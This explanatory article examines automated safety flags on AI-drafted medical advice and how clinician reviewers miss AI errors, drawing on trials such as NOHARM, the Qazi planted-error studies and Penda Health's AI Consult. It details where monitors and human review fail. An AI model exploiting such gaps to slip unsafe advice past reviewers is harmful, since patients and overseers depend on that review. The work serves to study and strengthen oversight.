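# Automated safety flags and human review of AI advice in medicine and law

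## What a safety flag adds to human review

In medicine, law and other fields where mistakes can do serious harm, organisations increasingly ask a professional to approve advice drafted by an AI system. A safety flag is a mark that a separate automated check puts on all or part of that advice to warn that something in it may be unsafe or false. Health authorities treat the human approval as the safeguard. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). The flag is meant to help professionals decide whether to approve the advice, but people disagree about whether it improves or worsens those decisions.

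Suppose a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks through a clinic's online portal whether she can use ibuprofen for a sore knee. A language model drafts a friendly reply saying she can take it for a few days with food. The reply is unsafe because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. A second model scores the draft, and a coloured light appears beside it. The doctor has two minutes to send the reply, change it or throw it away.

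The model that wrote the reply is the adviser, the second model is the flagging tool, and the doctor is the reviewer. A red light is a flag, and a green light or no mark is a clean result.

The patient is invented, but both pieces of software exist. Epic, which makes medical-records software, reports that its drafting tool has helped one American health system, Memorial Hermann, write more than 55,000 messages to patients. Clinicians who started from a draft saved an average of nine seconds per comment on a test result, so a flag that takes ten seconds to read would cancel the time saved. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built the checking tool, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, and tested it on messages from Stanford Health Care. The tool looks up as many as five similar questions from past patients, along with clinicians'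 replies. A language model then decides whether the new draft contains an error. If it finds one, it picks from a list of 59 error types and adds a confidence score and a written reason.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's role as shifting "from decision-maker to AI reviewer", with the clinician as the final check on the AI's advice.

### Kinds of flag, from the vaguest to the most forceful

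The least specific flag is a general warning, such as a standing line that the AI can make mistakes. It is produced without checking the reply, so the same words appear under the warfarin reply and under a correct reply about opening hours. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people handle AI errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) consider it among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt. The warning may make the doctor warier of every draft, but it does not indicate which draft is wrong.

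A score or traffic light depends on the case. Fixed rules can generate one. *MedFailBench* (2026), an open-source project for inspecting the safety of medical AI, includes a rule-based script that gives an answer provisional scores for safety, accuracy and three other qualities. A single language model can also generate one, as in AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its prompt contains local guidelines and sample cases for each colour. The clinician sees a green tick, a yellow bell that they may open or ignore, or a red pop-up that they must acknowledge before going on (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). AI Consult checks clinicians' own notes and decisions rather than an AI's draft, but the same lights would work for either. Penda's earlier tool, which used decision trees, worked well for the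 guidelines it covered but could not handle the variety of patients that a clinician sees in a day.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* bases its rating and traffic light on the mean of scores from three language models from different families, presumably so that no single model's blind spot determines the colour.

A doctor cannot tell from a passing result alone whether a safety tool had enough information to judge the draft. The tool in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), a language model trained to check medical answers, returns "Safe" only if the available information is enough to support that verdict. It returns "Unsafe" if missing or conflicting information leaves a real safety concern open. Many other tools flag only the errors they find, so a draft they don't flag may be fine, or the tool may have had no information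 to judge it by.

Highlighting passages narrows the reviewer's search further. MedGuard is trained to mark the risky sentence or, if a warning is missing, the place where it should go. In the warfarin reply, it would mark "yes, for a few days". Agreement among models can also determine which passages to mark. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) describes a set-up in which a diagnostician, a pharmacist and a general fact-checker, all played by models, each list the passages that a patient's record does not support. A moderator keeps only the passages that at least two of them listed. This reduces false alarms, but it could also discard a real dosing error that only the pharmacist model was likely to find. Marking one sentence also implies that the others were checked and found safe.

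A source check compares the draft with something outside it: the patient's record, a clinical guideline or, in legal work, a database of cases. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that splits a text into single claims, retrieves the most relevant facts from the patient's record for each, and has a language model mark the claim as Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed. In one AI-written hospital summary, the tool marked 27 of 30 claims as supported. One of the other three was that doctors had put the patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but the nurses had written that the tube was for a procedure. Such a check gives the doctor evidence to look at as well as a verdict. But it tests whether claims match a source, not whether advice is safe. The advice to the patient with the sore knee would still be dangerous even though the record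 would support every fact about the patient.

The strictest flag is a hold, which blocks the draft. *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer separately for clinical risk and for fabricated content, and releases it only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise the system rewrites the answer or withholds it. It answers patients directly, without a doctor's review. If a clinic ran the same check before human review, the reviewer would see only drafts that had passed. Penda's red pop-up is a milder hold, because the clinician can acknowledge it and carry on.

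### The basic terms

Suppose 20 of every 100 drafts reaching the doctor are unsafe. The tool flags 16 of the 100, and 12 of those are unsafe. These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Term | Meaning | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Overtrust | Relying on a system more than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants | The doctor sends the warfarin reply unread because last week's drafts were good |
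| Automation bias | The tendency to use an automated output in place of one's own search and judgement | The doctor looks at the light instead of the medication list |
| Error of commission | Following wrong automated advice | The doctor tells the patient to take ibuprofen because the draft does |
| Error of omission | Missing a problem because no automated tool pointed it out | The light is green, and the doctor never notices the warfarin |
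| Catch rate | The share of unsafe items that the reviewer detects and corrects | Without the tool, the doctor corrects 10 of the 20 unsafe drafts: 50% |
| Sensitivity | The share of unsafe items that the flagging tool flags | 12 of 20: 60% |
| Precision | The share of flagged items that are in fact unsafe | 12 of 16: 75% |
| Discrimination | The ability to tell good advice from bad, as distinct from being more or less cautious about all of it | The doctor rewrites the warfarin reply and leaves the correct replies alone |

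Overtrust here means relying too heavily on the tool, regardless of how the doctor feels about it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from overreliance, which is a behavior. A doctor who thinks poorly of the tool can still rely on it too much when she has forty messages waiting. The opposite failure is disuse, which means ignoring correct flags.

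The distinction between errors of commission and errors of omission comes from research on people working with one machine. With two machines, a single decision can involve both. A doctor who sends the warfarin reply after a green light from the flagging tool makes an error of commission by following the adviser's bad advice, and an error of omission by missing a danger because the tool did not flag it. A false flag can also cause an error of commission if it leads her to delete a correct sentence.

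Developers can measure a tool's sensitivity and precision without any doctor using it, and most published figures are of this kind rather than catch rates, which measure the doctor. The version of Chen and colleagues' tool that looks up past replies found 59 of the 102 specific errors that a physician had labelled in 100 messages, a sensitivity of 58%. It assigned 134 labels in all, so its precision was 44%. Flagged messages made up a larger share of that sample than of the full set, which probably inflates the sensitivity. The labels also include faults such as a lack of empathy, so a wrong label is not always a false alarm about safety. A claim-by-claim check in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) had a precision of between 44.7% and 50.6%, so about half the flags from a tool like that would send the doctor looking for an error that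 is not there.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling a signal from noise, defines discrimination exactly. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) applies the theory to people who work with alerts. Suppose each draft gives the doctor some impression of danger. Unsafe drafts give a stronger impression on average than safe ones, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, she cannot tell the groups apart. Her caution is a separate quantity, the cutoff above which an impression is alarming enough for her to act. The best cutoff depends on how common unsafe drafts are and how bad each kind of mistake is. A general warning can only move the cutoff, because better discrimination requires information about the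 particular draft.

### Acting on a flag, and relaxing after a clean result

When a tool flags a draft, a reviewer can stop to check it and perhaps change it. When the tool finds nothing, she may read less closely or not read at all. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, named the first response compliance and the second reliance. "Reliance" can be confusing because others, including Blanchard and colleagues, use it for letting any AI advice affect a decision. Douer and Meyer describe the two responses as somewhat independent, with different factors affecting each, so a doctor may check every flagged draft carefully but approve unflagged ones with little or no checking.

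A reviewer can reasonably be somewhat less cautious when the tool doesn't flag a draft. In the example, 20% of all drafts are unsafe, compared with 75% of flagged drafts (12 of 16) and just under 10% of unflagged drafts (8 of 84). In Douer and Meyer's model, a perfectly rational reviewer would act on weaker signs of danger when a draft is flagged and wait for stronger signs when it isn't. She makes a mistake if she relaxes more than the drop from 20% to about 10% justifies, for instance by treating the absence of a flag as proof that the draft is safe.

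Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, distinguish two ways people can relax when they have such support. A doctor may search less, for example by never opening the medication list. Or she may look as carefully as before but want stronger evidence before acting without a prompt. She sees the warfarin, remembers the interaction, and decides that a few days of ibuprofen can hardly matter because the safety flag is green. A study that recorded only where she looked would not detect this second form.

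A study that measures only what reviewers do with flagged drafts cannot show whether the tool helps. For example, a doctor might review 20 unsafe drafts, of which the tool flags 12. Without the tool, she corrects 6 of those 12 and 4 of the other 8, or 10 in all. With the tool, she corrects 10 of the 12, and the study correctly reports a rise from 50% to 83% on flagged drafts. If she reads the unflagged drafts as closely as before, her total rises to 14. If she stops reading them, it stays at 10. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on the tool's accuracy as well as on her behaviour. An experiment in which the tool flags every planted error has the same weakness, because it contains no unsafe drafts that the tool misses.

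Comparing three counts with and without the tool would settle what the flag adds: how many unsafe drafts reviewers catch among those the tool flags, how many they catch among those it misses, and how many good drafts they spoil with needless changes. Even these counts would measure only the outcome. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and letting it affect the decision. They note that nearly all studies measure the effect on the decision, while few measure doubt directly. For example, a doctor who sends the warfarin reply may have trusted it, or may have doubted it but had no time to check.

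### Three views of what flags do

Developers of flagging tools mostly start from the premise that reviewers have limited attention. Chung and colleagues argue that clinicians' vigilance alone cannot ensure the accuracy of machine-written clinical text, because subtle errors are hard to find among so much other text. On this view, a flag directs the doctor's limited time to the sentence that most needs checking.

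Others fear that reviewers will rely on the flag instead of doing the reading it should prompt. False reassurance was a main worry for workshop participants discussing *EndoExtract* (2026), a tool that extracts data from ultrasound reports, because highlighting could encourage users to skim critical fields and miss errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, reports complacency in both experts and novices and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

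Another view is that the reviewer adds too little for either effect to matter much. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, argues that AI alone will probably do better at the cognitive parts of medicine than a doctor working with AI, and that humans who correct it will tend to make its results worse. By contrast, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop."

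## What reviewers miss when nothing is flagged

The value of a flag depends on how many unsafe drafts reviewers catch without one. That number depends on how often the adviser gives dangerous advice and how often the professional reading it notices. A flagging tool mostly adds reading time if doctors already correct nearly all unsafe drafts, but even a mediocre tool might help if they correct few.

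### How often AI advice could do serious harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured dangerous advice using 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at a teaching hospital, with the original gaps and ambiguities left in. Across the cases, they listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic. A panel of 29 physicians, most of them specialists, rated whether each action would do more good than harm, and how harmful it would be to take an inappropriate action or omit an appropriate one. The team then scored the recommendations of 31 AI models against those ratings.

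The best model made at least one potentially severe error in about one case in 11.5 (9%), and the worst did so in one case in 4.5 (22%). Offering every patient only reassurance would have been more dangerous, with a severe failure in one case in 3.5. These figures describe what could happen if someone followed the advice, not how many patients were injured. The cases were hard enough for a doctor to want a specialist's opinion, so the rate for routine messages may well be lower.

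The models date from 2025, and developers have since replaced the leading ones with more capable systems, so current rates may be lower too. The size of any drop is hard to estimate from progress on other tests. Safety scores in NOHARM had correlations of 0.61 and 0.64 with two general AI benchmarks, so each benchmark alone leaves about 60% of the variation between models unexplained. A model's age, size and reasoning ability did not predict its safety score.

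Missing recommendations, such as a critical test that the model never proposed, made up 76.6% of the severe errors. Choosing actions at random would have given 63.9%, so the way the cases are built explains only part of the imbalance. These are omissions in the model's advice, not errors of omission by the reviewer. The best models made about 12 to 15 severe errors over the 100 cases. If the average share applied to them, 9 to 11 of those errors would be missing recommendations.

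A reviewer can check the statements in a draft, but to find what is missing she has to work out for herself what the draft should contain. Many doctors would struggle to do so. Wu and colleagues gave 30 of the cases to ten specialists in internal medicine, who could use ordinary reference sources but no AI. The share of cases in which every essential action was included was 15.6 percentage points higher for the average model than for the doctors. A doctor who would not have thought of a test herself is unlikely to notice that the draft omits it. But doctors and models may omit different things, so a reviewer could still fill some of the gaps.

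### How many errors doctors catch in a draft

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation much like the clinic in the warfarin example. Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 practising primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained serious errors:

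- a mistyped medicine name
- outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about a stomach bug to the family of a child who had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

At least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only five noticed the ketoacidosis. One doctor corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error.

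Between 35% and 45% of the 20 doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 doctors missed each error and at most nine sent the draft unchanged, so at least four must have edited each draft but left the error in. A clinic that treated editing as proof of careful review would have wrongly concluded that these doctors had checked the draft carefully.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that vigilance fell because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but testing it would require varying the share of faulty drafts. The simulation also does not show how many of these mistakes the doctors would have made writing alone, because all 20 worked from AI drafts.

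Lack of time probably explains some misses. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, built time pressure into their study of 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Each admission had two summaries of the patient's stay, one by the patient's own doctors and one by a tool that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) spent ten minutes with the patient's record and then had three minutes to improve each summary. They did not know which came from the AI.

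The residents changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. Small and colleagues interpret the lighter editing as a sign of better drafts. Senior doctors who compared the edited versions, also without knowing their origin, found the AI's accounts more complete. But they judged the doctors' account freer of invented or mistaken statements in 26% of 200 comparisons, and the AI's account in 9.5%. They saw no difference in the rest.

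Most of those differences were slight. The senior doctors attributed many of the AI's errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. The tool worked from summaries of summaries because the models could not take in a whole record, a limit that has largely disappeared in newer models. A harder problem for interpreting the study is that the senior doctors saw only the edited versions, so lighter editing could mean either that the AI's drafts had fewer faults or that the residents overlooked more of them.

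The hospital treated the result as a warning. It then linked every fact in an AI summary to the clinical note it came from, so that doctors could check it quickly, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*.

### Which errors get through

To measure what share of AI errors doctors catch, researchers have to compare the AI's original draft with the version the doctor signed. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that did this in a paediatric emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children who were going home to two groups. One group received documents assembled from a standard template, and the other received documents drafted by a language model and reviewed by a clinician. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them in the AI group.

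Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added (82%), but caught only six of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded incorrectly (27%). With 22 errors of each kind, the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The likely reason is that a clinician who has just seen the child notices an invented statement, because it matches nothing she remembers. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is easier to miss. "MS", for instance, can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Either phrase is plausible in a medical history, so a reader who is skimming has no reason to stop at the wrong one.

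The clinicians caught 24 of the 44 errors, or 55%, but that figure depends heavily on the mix of error types. If the model had made no unsupported additions, it would have made half as many errors, and equally careful clinicians would have caught only 27% of them. The number of errors left in the final documents would have fallen only from 20 to 16. As AI advisers improve, the errors that remain may increasingly be the ones that reviewers are bad at spotting.

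A flagging tool that found every unsupported addition but no wrong expansions could have prevented at most four of the 20 errors that got through, because clinicians were already removing the other unsupported additions. A tool that found only wrong expansions could have prevented up to 16. Sensitivity measured across all errors would not show this difference.

None of the discrepancies in the 117 final medical records counted as seriously consequential, and families understood the documents equally well in both groups. This is somewhat reassuring, but a small trial can easily miss rare events. When an event occurs in none of *n* cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*, which is about 5% for the 58 AI-assisted records.

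In the patient-message simulation, 15 of 20 doctors missed a child's life-threatening illness, which gives little support to the hope that clinicians overlook minor slips but catch dangerous errors. The simulation's four errors resemble the wrong expansions more than the inventions. The vaccination advice had once been correct, and the mistyped name was close to the name of a medicine. The replies about the clot and the child were dangerous because they did not tell anyone to seek urgent care. The warfarin reply also has a dangerous omission. Its advice on ibuprofen would suit many people with a sore knee, and nothing in the text indicates that it should have mentioned warfarin.

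### When wrong advice changes the doctor's own answer

Doctors may also follow wrong advice even when they know enough to reach the right answer themselves. Dratsch and colleagues published an influential experiment on this in 2023, before most hospitals had begun to use language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes its design. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

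Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Sánchez cautions against applying these numbers to real clinics. The AI was simulated, its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even experts, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy they lose in routine work.

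In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use or ignore diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and could also consult conventional references. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

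| Outcome | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation affects someone who reads it. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group with planted errors also received sound advice on three of the six cases. If that group's average covers all six cases and the whole raw loss in reasoning score fell on the three flawed ones, the loss on those was about 23 points.

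The result shows that physicians with such training remain vulnerable, a problem the traffic light in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is meant to address. It does not show that the course was useless, because, as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

A doctor may classify a case correctly and still choose the treatment plan that the wrong advice implies. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, so the residents did not have to interpret images. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was roughly right for half the residents and badly wrong for the other half. The residents assigned a BI-RADS grade and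 then chose between options such as a biopsy and a routine scan the following year.

When the estimate was wrong, the residents still graded 93 of 150 cases correctly, but in about 18 of those 93 (19.4%) they chose the management that fitted the wrong estimate. Their median confidence in the estimate, on a five-point scale, was 4 when it was right and 2 when it was wrong. Many of them evidently sensed a problem, but they did not always act on their doubt.

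Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that trainees rely on the estimate for reassurance when they have to decide what happens to the patient. This remains a guess. The residents answered each case once, with the estimate already in view, so the study cannot show that any of them changed their mind.

Bad estimates affected junior residents much more than senior ones. Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases with a good estimate and 45.3% with a bad one. For cancers, the drop was from 92% to 48%. Residents in their last two years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, dropped only from 90.7% to 89.3%. This is hard to reconcile with the results for Dratsch's very experienced radiologists, who lost 37 points. One possible reason is that the written reports stated the findings, whereas a radiologist looking at a mammogram has to decide what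 is there, and a suggestion can influence what she sees. Experience may protect reviewers mainly when the evidence against the advice is clearly laid out for them.

These three experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, and none has a group working without advice. Part of each gap may therefore reflect good advice helping rather than bad advice hurting. For example, if physicians working alone would have scored 78% on Qazi and colleagues' cases, then sound recommendations raised scores by about seven points and the flawed set lowered them by about five.

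### Whether the AI matters, or only the wrong information

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu make a different objection to the Qazi trial. They argue that it shows the effect of wrong information from any source. If they are right, a confident but mistaken colleague could have done the same damage, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for the result.

A further control group could separate the two explanations. It would receive the same flawed recommendations, word for word, but labeled as a human consultant's opinion. A fourth group would receive the sound recommendations under the same human label, in case physicians give less weight to people's advice in general. The researchers would then compare how far scores fall from sound to flawed advice under the AI and human labels. If the drops are equal, the label makes no difference. If the drop is larger under the AI label, the excess is due to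 the physicians' belief that a machine produced the advice. A group given no advice would show how well the physicians do alone.

An earlier experiment with a similar design favours the objection. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. Sánchez reports that diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. The NYU Langone study also favours the objection. The residents did not know which accounts the AI had written, so any errors they left in cannot have come from faith in the AI. The fluency of the text, or the kind of error it contained, is a more likely explanation.

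Still, changing a label tests only one way automation could matter. A clinic's AI may draft dozens of messages a day, most of them good, and a doctor who has approved hundreds without trouble may stop reading them closely. Few human colleagues send her so much work to approve. An experiment with six cases cannot reproduce that history, whoever the physicians believe wrote the advice.

The choice of remedy depends on why doctors accept wrong advice in an AI draft. If they defer to AI in particular, reminding them that a machine wrote the draft might help. If they are swayed by plausible wrong information from any source, they need help finding the errors in the draft, which a flag could give. But these doctors may also trust the flagging tool when it raises a wrong flag or misses an error.

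## The case that flags help reviewers catch unsafe advice

Supporters of flags emphasize reviewers' limited attention because even an inaccurate tool can help a reviewer who can't check everything. Suppose a doctor has 40 drafts to approve, two of them are unsafe, and she has time to check only eight properly. If she picks the eight at random, she will find an average of 0.4 unsafe drafts a day. If a tool picks them and seven of its eight flags are false, she will still find one. That is two and a half times as many, even though the tool missed the other unsafe draft.

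Doctors don't pick which advice to check at random, so flags would improve less on a doctor's own hunches than on random checks. But the check is cheap. AI Consult, the traffic-light tool at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, cost an average of four US cents per patient in a trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It responds in under three seconds on average, according to Korom and colleagues. Its designers wanted it to check every visit, interrupt only for a material risk, and leave the decision to the clinician.

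Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, measured how often an alert helps doctors catch a finding they have already missed. They showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments. Ten of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and five of those ten were subtle cases. The doctors judged each X-ray and then saw it again with the output of a commercial AI system, which drew a box around any pneumothorax it had found. In 339 readings of the subtle cases, doctors first answered that there was no pneumothorax. After the alert, they chose to order a CT scan in 211 of those readings (62%).

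The alerts made the doctors more willing to order a CT mainly when the X-ray showed a pneumothorax. The share of cases in which they would order one rose by 31.6 percentage points for X-rays with a pneumothorax and by 5.7 points for those without. These figures are rough, because the questions before and after the alert did not match exactly and 30% of the paired answers were inconsistent. Cırıl and colleagues also used only X-rays that the AI had read correctly, so the doctors never faced a false alarm or a missed case. Even though the AI was always right, the alert did not lead the doctors to choose a scan in 128 of the 339 readings.

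### The traffic-light trial

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial posted in June 2026 by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues, tested a flag on an AI's advice to doctors. It follows their 2025 trial, in which planted errors lowered the scores of physicians trained to use AI. In the new trial, 72 physicians, also trained to use AI, worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted a clinically significant error in three of the six recommendations. Unlike in 2025, both groups could see the flawed advice, but they differed in what appeared beside it.

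The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case. The other was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light.

According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the mean of the three ratings determines the light's colour. The light is red if the mean is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models give 100%. If the benchmark accuracy is 90%, ratings of 95, 92 and 80 average 89 and give a red light. Ratings of 100, 100 and 75 average almost 92 and give an orange light, although one model's confidence is much lower. A standard safety warning stays on the screen even when the light is green.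 A physician using this light would probably see fewer green results than one using a tool that shows green whenever it finds no error.

One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, also generated the advice. This would be a weakness in a clinic, since a model may well be confident in its own mistakes. The trial largely avoids the problem because the researchers planted the errors, but this also made the errors easier for all three models to detect than ChatGPT's own would have been.

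Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is good evidence that the display helped, but the benefit could be anything from slight to large. The gain is not directly comparable to the 14-point drop that flawed advice caused in the 2025 trial, because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians, and the new trial had no group that received only sound advice.

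The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, and very different effects could produce them:

| What the display did | Change on the three flawed cases | Change on the three sound cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped only with bad advice | +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 |
| Helped with bad advice but cast doubt on good advice | +20.2 | −5.0 | +7.6 |
| Made physicians reason more carefully about everything | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |

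A clinic would want the first or third of these effects more than the second. As in the 2025 trial, the score covers the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis, so a physician could gain points by writing a fuller answer while still accepting the planted error.

The average also does not show the effect of a wrong light. The registration provides for a comparison between colours, but the most informative cases would be flawed recommendations that received an orange or green light and sound ones that received a red. Six cases can include only a few of either. A trial meant to measure the harm from wrong lights would need to include many of them deliberately.

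### Which of the two cues worked

The treatment group saw both cues and the control group saw neither, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The benchmark figure alone might have produced the whole effect by reminding physicians that ChatGPT makes mistakes. If so, a clinic could display one sentence at the top of the screen instead of paying for three models. The light alone might have produced the effect, or the cues might work only together. The last explanation is plausible because red means "less confident than ChatGPT's usual accuracy", and a physician who has not seen the usual accuracy may not know how worried to be.

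An experiment with four groups would settle this: one would see neither cue, one only the benchmark figure, one only the light, and one both. The researchers could then check whether the two cues together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. A fifth group could see lights with their colours shuffled among the cases. If that group improved as much as the group with real lights, the benefit would come from the light making physicians pause, not from the models' ratings.

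An experiment with 272 participants suggests that the safety flag mattered more than the benchmark figure. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but telling them how it had done on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. This support is indirect, since a track record on similar cases differs from three models' assessments of the current answer. But both are specific to the case, unlike the benchmark figure.

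### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

Six written cases under supervision differ greatly from work in a clinic. AI Consult has had a far larger test, with real patients. Michigan Public (2026) reports the experience of Njeri, a clinical officer who uses the tool. Clinical officers complete a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant, and she credits the tool's double-check with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She said the child "would have just gone home."

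Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool, AI Consult. It ran silently for the others, so the researchers knew which alerts they would have received. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits. Those figures imply that treatment errors were common, occurring in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

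The alerts changed little at first. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert still unresolved, which began at 35–40% both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it. Penda then had respected colleagues coach clinicians and showed each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 12.7% afterwards.

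The clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. In the group that could see the lights, the share of visits with at least one red first response from the tool fell from 45% to 35%, while in the other group it stayed at 45–50%. This is some evidence against the worry that safety alerts make people careless, at least over eleven weeks.

The colours helped predict most kinds of error. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits whose final light for diagnosis was red, 35.3% of those with yellow and 20.5% of those with green. For the choice of tests, however, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour.

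Several limitations weaken these results somewhat. OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, paid for the study and helped analyse and report it. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The physicians judged written notes, which clinicians had been coached to complete in a way that cleared the red alerts. The largest improvement, 32%, was in taking and recording the patient's history, where better notes are hardest to tell from better care. Patients in both groups were about equally likely to feel better.

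Agweyu and colleagues then tested the tool's effect on patient outcomes in a randomised trial of 9,691 patients, seen by 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment can reverse the direction of the effect because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the tool group and 401 to the other. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely and a small one remains possible.

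The documented decisions did improve again. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. The title of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* fairly describes these secondary results, but a reader could easily take it to mean that patients did better.

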